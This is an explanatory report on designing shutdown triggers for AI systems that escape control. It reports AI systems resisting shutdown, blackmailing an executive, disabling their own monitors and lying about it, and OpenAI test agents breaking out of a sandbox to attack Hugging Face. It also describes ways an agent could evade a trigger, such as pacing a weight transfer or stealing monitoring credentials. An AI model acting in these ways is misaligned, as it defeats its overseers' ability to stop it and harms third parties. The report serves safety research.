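# Shutdown triggers for AI systems that are already out of control

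## What is a shutdown commitment, and why is loss of control its hardest test?

A shutdown commitment is a promise to stop an AI system if a stated condition is met. The people responsible for the system make it in advance so that they don't have to debate the decision during an emergency. It is a kind of if-then commitment, the usual term in AI policy for a rule that ties an action to a condition. In most such rules, the condition is something staff can measure while the system is still under control. For example, if a test finds that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company doesn't release the model until it has better safeguards. The model stays on the company's own machines throughout and can be switched off at any time.

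A shutdown commitment is harder to keep when the trigger is loss of control, meaning that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer constrain or stop it through its ordinary controls. By then, they may have no way to do what they promised. The system may have altered its logs, the stop command may have no effect, and the staff who should act may not know that anything is wrong. Read strictly, a promise to stop a system that nobody can stop is empty. Whether the commitment can still have any practical effect depends on what the system needs to run and who else controls those things.

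### What there is to stop

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs. What it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that determine which output it produces for a given input. Developers set the weights by training the model, and running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference. An AI agent uses a model to pursue a goal over many steps, with little or no human oversight. It can write files, act on websites and hand tasks to other agents.

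Running a large model requires AI chips, such as GPUs, which do many calculations in parallel. Data centres hold thousands of these chips, along with network links and a large power supply. Many AI users rent data centre capacity from a cloud provider.

A model's weights are a file, so whoever has a copy and enough chips can run the model somewhere else. But an agent can act only while chips are running inference. Those chips need electricity, and they need a network link if the agent is to affect anything outside the building. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) calls these survival dependencies, and adds factories and robots for a system that needs to keep running on a global scale.

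### Control runs through channels

*Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) defines control as monitoring a system once it exists and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop. Reports come out of the system and commands go in through particular channels, such as a log file, a stop command, an administrator's password or a power cable. Safety engineers often analyse accidents as failures in the loop between a controller and what it controls. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies that method to AI, but only to a simple loop, leaving aside systems with several agents and systems with no single controller.

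Loss of control means that every ordinary channel through which the responsible people constrain or stop the system has failed. A promise to stop the system in that event is not contradictory as long as someone can still stop it through another channel. If no such channel works, the condition that should trigger the shutdown also makes it impossible.

Whether such a channel exists depends on wiring, passwords and contracts, so logic alone can't settle it. The channel has to be independent of the AI system. Two stop buttons that send their commands through the same server amount to one channel if the system has administrator rights on that server. The reports used to decide on a shutdown have to be independent too. A power breaker beyond the system's reach is of little use if the only evidence that someone should throw it comes from a log the system can edit.

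### Three definitions of loss of control

How much a trigger can achieve also depends on the wording of its condition, and existing wordings differ considerably. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey guided by more than 100 experts, has the most demanding one. In its scenarios, nobody controls the AI systems any longer, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible".

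If regaining control is impossible, no trigger can help, by definition. If it is extremely costly, there is still a way to do it, but people must decide whether to accept the consequences, such as shutting down a data centre on which thousands of other customers depend or, in the worst cases, cutting off a region's electricity. Gruetzemacher bases a scheme of emergency planning on this difference, with response plans for costly cases and preventive work for impossible ones. Gruetzemacher also proposes physically operated rapid-shutdown controls for energy infrastructure, and hardware that requires cryptographic authorisation before an autonomous system may act. Measures like these, if installed before control is lost, could turn an impossible case into a costly one.

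The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* uses the softer phrase "no clear path" to regaining control. This leaves open that a path might exist that nobody has found yet, and a shutdown commitment is one way to define it in advance.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) describe loss of control as situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition applies whether or not control can be recovered. It includes cases that one phone call to a cloud provider would end, so a shutdown trigger can very often help. But the definition is hard to use as a trigger, because "adequately" is a judgement and the consequences may become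 visible only at a late stage. Somani and colleagues found no clear industry thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response.

The definition of loss of control that best suits a shutdown commitment comes from *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a study by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. It describes a system that has gone so far beyond its authorised constraints that the human operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. Under this definition the operator has lost control, but a cloud provider, chip maker or power company may still have it, and a commitment can make use of them. A second wording in the same study adds the ability to return the system to "a previous safe state". A shutdown doesn't achieve this, because stopping an agent doesn't undo the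 emails it has sent or the files it has deleted.

These differences affect whether a real event counts as loss of control. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers regard this as the first real loss of control. The event fits RAND's definition far better than that of Bengio and colleagues, because its immediate consequences were limited. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, responded to the range of definitions by grading cases as deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

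A grade or warning level also lets people write a condition that is met earlier. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues set out five levels above normal operation. At level 1, the signs appear only in research. At level 3, they form consistent patterns across several deployments. At level 5, the control mechanisms themselves are compromised and corrective measures do not work. A commitment that takes effect only at level 5 therefore depends on equipment when it is least likely to function. One that takes effect at level 3 or 4 is more likely to work, but will cause more shutdowns when nobody has lost control. The levels describe AI use in general more than the condition of one system, so anyone using them in a trigger would first have to adapt them to a single system.

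### The five parts of a trigger

A trigger is the condition that starts a shutdown, together with the device or person that checks it. Halting the system once the condition is met requires a signal, a decision rule, someone with authority, an actuator that carries out the stop, and confirmation that the stop worked.

In a hypothetical case, a small firm rents one server from a cloud provider and uses it to run a single AI agent that maintains the firm's software. The agent's weights are stored on the same server. The firm can normally stop the agent by logging in to the server or by using a stop command in the agent's program. The agent has administrator rights because its work requires them. It changes the server's settings, and both controls stop working.

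The agent's own log is a poor signal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) advises that monitoring should run independently of the agent and not rely on its reporting. The provider's network equipment meets that standard because it measures the data leaving the server and the agent has no permissions on it. Tonight it shows a large flow of data to an unfamiliar address.

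The firm needs a decision rule, set beforehand, for how much of this evidence is enough. The rule might require five one-minute readings in a row above a certain limit, plus a failed login. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making such a switch work.

Then someone must have the authority to apply the rule. A provider will hesitate to cut off a paying customer because a stranger says it should, and an agent with access to the firm's email could email the provider that nothing is wrong. The rental contract could name two people the provider's engineer must call, or it could allow the engineer to act alone.

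The actuator is a remote power switch on the rack that the provider operates over its own network. The engineering is easy for a case this small. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that at a local level "you literally unplug a cable", though defenders have to know where the system is running. If the firm's agent had instead called a model in its developer's data centre, the developer could have stopped the agent by revoking the firm's access key, and the server would have held no weights to copy.

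When the server's power draw falls to zero and its traffic ends, the firm can confirm only that the server has stopped. The agent may have sent its weights elsewhere, and Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system could leave dormant copies behind, so that lifting the containment too soon would bring the old situation back. To confirm that the agent itself has stopped, the firm also has to find out where the large flow of data went and whether anyone is using the agent's passwords from another machine.

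Whether that search turns up anything depends on how quickly the system is stopped. The stopping time runs from the first loss of control to the actual halt and includes detection, decision and execution. If detection takes the firm 5 minutes, the engineer's telephone calls 10 and the power switch 1, the stopping time is 16 minutes. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the copying began at the moment control was lost, the stop comes just in time. On a connection ten times as fast, the copy is complete in under two minutes, and shutting down the server no longer stops the system. Real stopping times can be far longer. OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop an agent that had got onto the internet from a training sandbox, a closed-off environment for running AI systems (Stan,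 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

All five parts must work in the same incident. If each works 90 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, the trigger works with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

### Stopping on a signal and stopping on silence

A kill switch stops a system when someone sends it a signal. The provider's power switch is one, since it cuts the current when a message arrives. A dead-man switch stops the system when an expected signal fails to arrive. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every chip in a data centre should need a message from the authorities each minute to keep operating. The small firm could have a modest version, in which an employee confirms every ten minutes that all is well, using a computer outside the agent's reach. If no confirmation came, the provider's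 switch would turn the server off.

If a storm or the agent cuts the line between the firm and the provider, the firm's message never reaches the kill switch and the agent keeps running. A dead-man switch would turn the power off, even if the agent had done nothing wrong. Engineers call a device fail-safe if a fault in the device itself leads to a stop. A kill switch that depends on a working line is not fail-safe, because a broken line prevents the stop, and the fault may stay hidden until someone needs the switch. A dead-man switch can still fail to stop the agent. The relay that should break the circuit can stick closed, and an agent that learns to forge the confirmation can keep its own power on.

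Stopping a system when confirmations cease is particularly attractive for a promise about loss of control, because the people who made the promise do their part while they are still in control, by setting up the switch. If they later lose every channel to the system, their confirmations no longer reach it and it stops, without anyone having to notice the problem, decide to act or reach anything in time. This works only if the confirmations end when control is lost. If an employee confirms every ten minutes out of habit, without looking, a runaway agent will keep running.

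### A stop that does not need consent

In everyday speech, "shutdown" can mean a user telling an agent to stop, which requires the agent to comply, or an engineer cutting the power, which doesn't. Emergency plans tend to mix the two.

Casper and Mindermann call for shutdown mechanisms that don't depend on the agent's consent. They want agents to be interruptible, meaning that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. Developers should build these outside the agent's reasoning loop, the cycle in which the model assesses its situation and picks the next step. They cite advice from Singapore's government that kill switches should run on a separate control plane, a layer of management software that the agent cannot access. They also note that leading AI companies prohibit agents from interfering with their own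 shutdown. By itself, a prohibition works only if the agent obeys it, but an operating system that denies the agent permission to interfere can also stop a disobedient agent, as long as the agent finds no flaw in the operating system.

Casper and Mindermann wrote that document's advice on agents for ones that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. They set aside agents that work exactly as engineered and pursue the wrong goals effectively, which is an important limit for loss of control. An agent of that kind with strong hacking skills could attack a separate control plane, because the control plane is also software. A breaker that can only be moved by hand isn't vulnerable to hacking, but someone has to be nearby and willing to pull it.

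## Can the system itself be relied on to stop?

Stopping a system without its cooperation requires equipment it can't reach and someone to use it. It would be simpler to build a system that stops whenever people ask, as many programs already do. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has no information about its off switch and no way to interfere with it, so whether it stops depends only on people. But an agent that can model its own off switch and has passwords, email and access to other servers may or may not stop, depending on its goals.

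Almost any goal gives such an agent a reason to keep running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument doesn't require the agent to have a survival instinct or feelings. In this literature, saying that an agent wants or prefers something means only that it acts as if it did.

### The off-switch game

One way to remove an agent's reason to resist shutdown is to make it unsure whether its plan is good. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. The robot's only aim is to benefit the human, but it doesn't know the value to the human of the action it is considering. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

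Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a perfectly rational human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The difference of 4 is the robot's incentive to leave the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot believes the action could be good or bad.

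Real people sometimes choose wrongly, by stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. If the human does this at rate *e*, waiting yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*. At *e* = 0.4 this equals 2, the same as acting at once, and above that rate the robot does better to bypass the switch. The limit is much stricter for a confident robot. If it puts the chance of a good result at 0.95, acting at once yields 9 and waiting yields 9.5 − 10*e*, so it does better to bypass the switch when the human errs more than 5% of the time. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot defers only while the human's error rate is below the robot's estimate of its own chance of being wrong.

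People would sometimes want a system to resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. Their model of human error also favours deference more than a fixed error rate would, because the human in it errs less often when more is at stake. Designers could try to keep the robot permanently unsure of what people want, but a robot that underrates its own knowledge does its job badly, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

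The result also depends on what the human and the robot each know. In the original game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the action. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives both players private information. In this version, giving either player more information can make the AI defer more or less.

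Human operators are likely to err most often in an emergency, when a shutdown commitment matters most. They are hurried, and if the agent has altered its logs, they are judging from false evidence. An agent that takes this into account has grounds to treat their stop command as a mistake. The game also assumes that the robot is working for the human's benefit. If training has left it with some other goal, the human's decision carries no information about how to achieve that goal, and the robot loses this reason to defer.

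### Thornley's theorems

Thornley considers agents that may have any kind of goal. Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems show why these requirements are hard to combine.

In the setting of the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press. Under the theorem's conditions, an agent that prefers to stay on will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers to be off will reliably try to cause it. The conditions look innocuous:

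- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
- Moving probability between outcomes it ranks as equal makes no difference to it.
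- It is indifferent to tampering with the button as such, and ranks only what follows.

An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but the Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will seldom lack one. The theorem keeps the first two conditions and adds completeness, which means that, given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts among runs of the same length. If it ranks a short run with three facts equal to a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to the short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs are ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent prefers one length of run to the other, which may give it a reason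 to interfere with the button.

Interference takes time and computing power, but a patient agent may still find it worthwhile. The Third Theorem adds the assumption that the agent ranks two runs equally if they achieve the same at every step and end in shutdown at the same time. It follows that the more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice early on to control the button later. For example, an agent that would rather find 101 facts in the next step than 50 now will give up the 50 if this prevents a shutdown and lets it find the 101. An impatient agent would be safer but of little use for long tasks.

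Developers could train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button, but Thornley doubts that anyone could tell whether the training had worked. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still talk people out of pressing it, build a decoy or create a copy of itself that doesn't respond to it. The aversion might also be too weak to hold when the agent meets an unusually large opportunity. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) addresses this weakness. According to Perez's summary of the proof in *The Law of Stop* (2026), no finite penalty could make disobeying a stop command never worthwhile, so the command has to rank above every other objective. Even then, the infrastructure around the agent must be able to cope with the stop.

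In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) disputes how much Thornley's First Theorem shows, because it concerns an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. The agent's preferences may change once it is asked, just as a dog that wants to eat something disgusting may drop it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could end badly, and an agent that respects human wishes will care whether it ignores that request. Thorstad argues that getting from the theorem to a catastrophe also requires assuming that the agent is badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, and that Thornley hasn't established this.

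This is a fair objection to using the theorem as a forecast. But someone designing a last-resort trigger doesn't need to show that an unconcerned agent is likely. The trigger exists for the case in which training has failed, so its designer can't assume the system will respect human wishes.

Thornley regards the theorems as a guide to solutions, since a safe agent must break at least one of their conditions, and is exploring agents that break completeness. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in small grid worlds to collect coins efficiently within a run of any given length, but to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that such an agent will choose at random between a short run and a long one even when the long one yields far more coins. This lowers performance, and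 how much that matters depends on how often an agent's work requires it to keep itself running.

### An AI that seeks its own shutdown

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes giving the AI the primary goal of shutting down. Useful work is its secondary goal, which it pursues if it can't achieve the first. The AI runs in a deliberately weak sandbox inside a much stronger one, with a simple, reliable shutdown button between the two. An AI of the expected ability can't get out of the inner sandbox, so it does its work. An AI capable enough to be dangerous gets out, presses the button and stops.

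This only works if any dangerous ability the AI gains is enough to get it out of the inner sandbox. Conitzer suggests a public website that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted web access, or learned to manipulate people into visiting the site, could shut itself down immediately. Puzzles that require understanding other minds could be another exit, provided they are easier to solve than the people the AI talks to are to manipulate.

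Under the proposal, no one would need to notice that the AI had become too capable. But it has several weaknesses, most of which Conitzer points out. The AI might shut itself down in a destructive way, or first create other AIs to make sure it stays off. It might not have the intended goal at all, because the training that instils goals is imperfect. A model with a strong trained habit of completing every objective might postpone the shutdown until it had finished its secondary task, possibly by making major changes in the world. If the AI stays on for years, society may come to depend on it before it manages to shut itself down.

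Conitzer also gives an informal proof that developers using this design would never create a dangerous AI, but the proof depends on four assumptions. For every dangerous set of abilities, a weaker set must already be enough to reach the button. Developers must test an AI with that weaker set before building a stronger one. That AI must press the button immediately. The developers must then stop building stronger AIs, although they could easily strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer recommends the design only as an addition to other safeguards. The design offers little protection against a system whose training has gone wrong, because the same training has to produce the wish to shut down.

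### Do current models resist?

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (revised January 2026). As Thorstad describes it, each model had to solve maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, it was told that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Perez gives a top rate of 97 per cent for the same experiments.

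Instructions to comply with shutdown reduced resistance much more in some models than in others. When the instruction was in the user's message, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when it was told that shutdown had priority over literally everything else. Perez reports that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally outrank what a user types, than when it was in the user's message.

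Researchers dispute whether any of this shows a drive for self-preservation. In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were simply confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. According to Thorstad, three leading models stopped resisting once the experimenters explained that they could allow the shutdown by running the command again. They also stopped when told that the reason for the shutdown was that a more capable system would replace them. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more strongly after hearing this. Thorstad adds that the original study used a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4.

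The evidence for a survival drive is therefore weak. But an operator who relies on a spoken or written stop command cares more about whether it works than why it fails. A hurried command mid-task may well be ambiguous in this way, and the Grok 4 results show that wording that stops one model may not stop another.

Rates also depend heavily on the situation. In an Anthropic study that Perez cites, models in a simulated company learned that an executive planned to decommission them, and the leading models blackmailed the executive in 79 to 96 per cent of runs. On a 2026 benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios by Chen and colleagues, the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16 per cent, among the lowest for the types of misbehaviour tested. Perez also describes an agent that was too obedient. A stranger changed his display name to match that of the agent's owner, and the agent followed his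 instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator privileges. An agent has to check who is giving a stop command, because otherwise anyone could use the command for sabotage.

An agent can also undermine a stop without refusing a command. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases from internal coding work in which agents weakened the systems that monitored them. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one agent switched off security alerts after an instruction not to send messages in the workplace chat. Another removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI didn't rate the cases among its most severe. It couldn't tell whether the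 agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. Either way, the people who could have ordered a stop would have lost the information that would lead them to order it.

### Stopping an agent with text

A website owner can't cut the power to a malicious agent running on someone else's computer, but can control what it reads on the site. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark for testing whether text on a web page can make such an agent halt. It contains 550 malicious requests of eight kinds, including harassment, collecting personal data and scanning websites for vulnerabilities. The researchers placed a message in the second page each agent visited and recorded whether the agent stopped before doing any harm.

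The study compared four messages. The first was a direct order to stop, written like a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. The second was a legal warning that cited computer-crime laws. The third was a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to trigger refusals. The fourth came from AutoGuard, a method that searches by trial and error for text that convinces the model its task is illegitimate.

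An agent that used Grok-4.3 and could see images gave the best single result, halting in 98 per cent of the runs in which it reached AutoGuard's text. Averaged over all combinations of agent and model, AutoGuard's text stopped 47 per cent of runs, the direct order 46 per cent, the legal warning 23 per cent and the optimised string 4 per cent. Averaged across the four messages, GPT-5.2 halted in 46 per cent of runs and Google's Gemma 4 in 9 per cent.

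Lee and colleagues then gave GPT-5.2 agents 250 harmless tasks to see whether the messages would disrupt legitimate work. The halting rates in the table below are shares of all malicious runs with GPT-5.2, including those in which the model refused before it reached the message.

| Message on the page | Malicious runs halted by the message | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79% |
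| Direct order to stop | 53% | 1% |
| AutoGuard's text | 50% | 22% |
| Legal warning | 32% | 2% |
| Optimised string | 6% | 48% |

None of the effective messages reliably stopped malicious agents without also stopping harmless ones. The direct order stopped about half of the malicious runs but also ruined almost all of the legitimate work.

Real halting rates would probably be lower, because the experiment ensured that the agent read the message. More importantly, the message is only another input, so whether the agent halts still depends on the model's disposition. When the agents' system prompt told them to ignore such messages, the average halting rate fell to 16 per cent for AutoGuard's text and 8 per cent for the direct order. The legal warning had almost no effect on a model whose publisher had removed its safety training. Ordinary security work may weaken the method further, since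 training agents to ignore instructions hidden in web pages also trains them to ignore this kind of kill switch.

Even an agent that obeys a shutdown order perfectly might halt while the subagents it started keep running. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) separate the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which counts as complete only when any subagents have also stopped.

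Perez considers the software around the model a more dependable place to stop the system. When a model "sends" an email, it only outputs a request, and a conventional program with access to the email account sends the email. Revoking that program's access stops the emails, whatever the model outputs. This works as long as the agent can't restore the access or get it elsewhere.

### What a known trigger does to behaviour

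A trigger can influence an agent before it fires if the agent has information about it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses tripwires in *Superintelligence* (2014), which are checks that watch an AI for signs of danger and can be used to shut it down. Conitzer notes that designers may not know what to look for, especially if the AI is trying to avoid detection.

An agent that knew the small firm's rule from the earlier example could avoid triggering it. The rule required five one-minute readings in a row above a limit, plus a failed login. Copying the 140 gigabytes of weights at full speed took about 19 minutes. If the agent repeatedly sent data for four minutes and paused for one, it would finish in about 23 minutes without producing five high readings in a row. Perez, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, warns of the same effect on a larger scale. A more capable system can better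 predict which attempts to gain power people would detect, and may make only those it expects to go unnoticed, so fewer visible incidents need not mean less danger.

On the other hand, a credible stop might deter the agent from trying to escape. Suppose that staying within its limits is worth 2 to the agent's goal, escaping is worth 10 and a shutdown is worth 0. If the trigger works with probability *q*, an escape attempt is worth 10 × (1 − *q*), which is less than 2 only if *q* is above 0.8. The five-part trigger from the earlier calculation works 59 per cent of the time, so an attempt would be worth about 4 and the agent would still try. A trigger that works 90 per cent of the time would deter it by reducing the value of an attempt to 1.

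This calculation depends on the agent's own estimate of *q*, and the agent may be able to lower *q* by tampering with the trigger first. Deterrence also requires an agent that prefers to keep running, and under Thornley's First Theorem such an agent tries to prevent shutdown. The threat would not affect an agent that was neutral about shutdown, and Conitzer's AI might misbehave to cause a shutdown.

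Operators can get some of the deterrent effect by disclosing that a trigger exists while keeping its signals and limits secret. An agent then can't time its transfers around a five-minute rule unless the rule is written in a file it can read.

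## Who would notice that control has been lost, and from what signals?

Even a well-hidden trigger does nothing unless a person or a program detects that its condition has been met. In the best-documented case so far, the victim knew a week before the developer did. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut the agents out and published a notice before OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible.

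### From May to 20 July 2026

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. They installed software from Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's own servers. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a training run on 8 May in which an agent got a spreadsheet task that depended on web files it couldn't reach. The agent attacked Artifactory to get online. The attack failed, but the agent left a file behind. Four days later, another agent wrote a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own, and the store became a message board for agents working on separate tasks.

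By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI observed message board activity and forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

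The agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. While investigating the outage on 5 July, responders discovered an unauthorised administrator account, and OpenAI took Artifactory offline. The company brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), it believed it had fixed the problem. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board, although one team had seen it in May and the 27 June responders had identified it.

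Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon. Early on 11 July they got a Hugging Face server to disclose confidential data, and later that day they ran their own commands on the company's machines. They pushed further into its systems until 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents used the main message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time. The investigators think that an outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. The attack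 had already slowed, possibly by accident, before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity connected with Artifactory. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests at 17:37.

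On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files its agents had stored on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because an attacker had used them, which is how OpenAI learned that the attacker was its own agents (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI continued shutting down the models involved until 29 July.

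### How long it took

*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) puts the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. The other times below come from OpenAI's report.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees forbidden internet access (about 26 May) | OpenAI begins stopping the tests (19 July) | about 54 days |
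| First security alert (27 June) | First disclosure of Hugging Face data (11 July) | 14 days |
| First security alert (27 June) | OpenAI begins stopping the tests (19 July) | 22 days |
| Agents regain internet access (8 July, 00:06) | Alert that leads to the stop (19 July, 12:03) | 11 days 12 hours |
| First disclosure of Hugging Face data (11 July, 04:38) | Last action at Hugging Face (13 July, 14:14) | 2 days 10 hours |
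| First disclosure of Hugging Face data (11 July, 04:38) | OpenAI identifies its models as the attacker (20 July) | about 9 days |
| Alert that leads to the stop (19 July, 12:03) | OpenAI begins stopping the tests (19 July, 17:37) | 5 hours 34 minutes |

What went wrong depends on when OpenAI lost control. If it lost control on 8 July, when the agents got back onto the internet, it took about 281 hours to begin the stop, and 98 per cent of that time passed before the alert, so a faster off switch would have made almost no difference. If it lost control on 26 June, when agents became administrators of Artifactory, detection was quick, because an alert came within 28 hours. Most of the delay over the next three weeks arose because staff first judged a stop unnecessary and later believed they had solved the problem.

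The last five and a half hours before the stop also mattered. At 14:43 on 19 July, after the alert, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials may be able to interfere with the tool meant to detect it.

OpenAI says the activity that triggered the 19 July alert targeted its own infrastructure and was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not targeted OpenAI's systems, the company might not have known what its models had done until someone else told it.

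### Deciding in advance what counts as a warning

The responders on 27 June knew about the message board and the route into the network, but apparently had no agreed rule for what to do about such findings. OpenAI has since begun to define severity levels for this kind of behaviour. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose using indications and warning, a general method that American intelligence analysts developed after the Second World War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups.

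The method separates indicators from indications. An indicator is a behaviour that analysts have described beforehand as a possible step towards loss of control, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The list of indicators determines what staff should look for, and one or more indications can trigger a response the organisation has planned.

Unauthorised resource acquisition is probably the easiest of the study's seven indicators to build into a trigger. It covers attempts to obtain networks, permissions or data beyond what the system is allowed. Ordinary security tools already record signs of it, such as unexpected network connections and unusual permission requests.

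Scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developers didn't intend, is much harder to detect. The study lists made-up explanations and missing or inconsistent records of a model's reasoning as signs of it. But software faults also cause records to go missing, and models also make things up when they aren't scheming.

Self-preservation includes resisting shutdown and hiding errors to avoid correction. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an AI coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its operator that the data couldn't be restored. They treat this as evidence of deception, self-preservation and scheming. Operators can confirm from a log that the assistant deleted the data and made a false statement, but to call the episode self-preservation, they must also interpret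 why it did so. If a shutdown trigger depends on such interpretations, people will argue about them when it should fire.

The events of late June would have counted as unauthorised resource acquisition. The message board also comes close to the study's indicator for manipulation, which includes AI systems coordinating in ways that circumvent human control. But the seriousness of this is unclear from the study's warning levels, because two indicators together in one system meet a criterion for level 3, while behaviour seen only in research or controlled evaluations belongs at level 1. ExploitGym was a controlled evaluation, so staff who went by the setting could have chosen level 1 and let the test continue.

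Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that control may be lost in ways nobody has listed. They also warn that AI systems can act faster than people can respond, so at the highest levels there may be too little time to intervene after detection.

### What the developer can see

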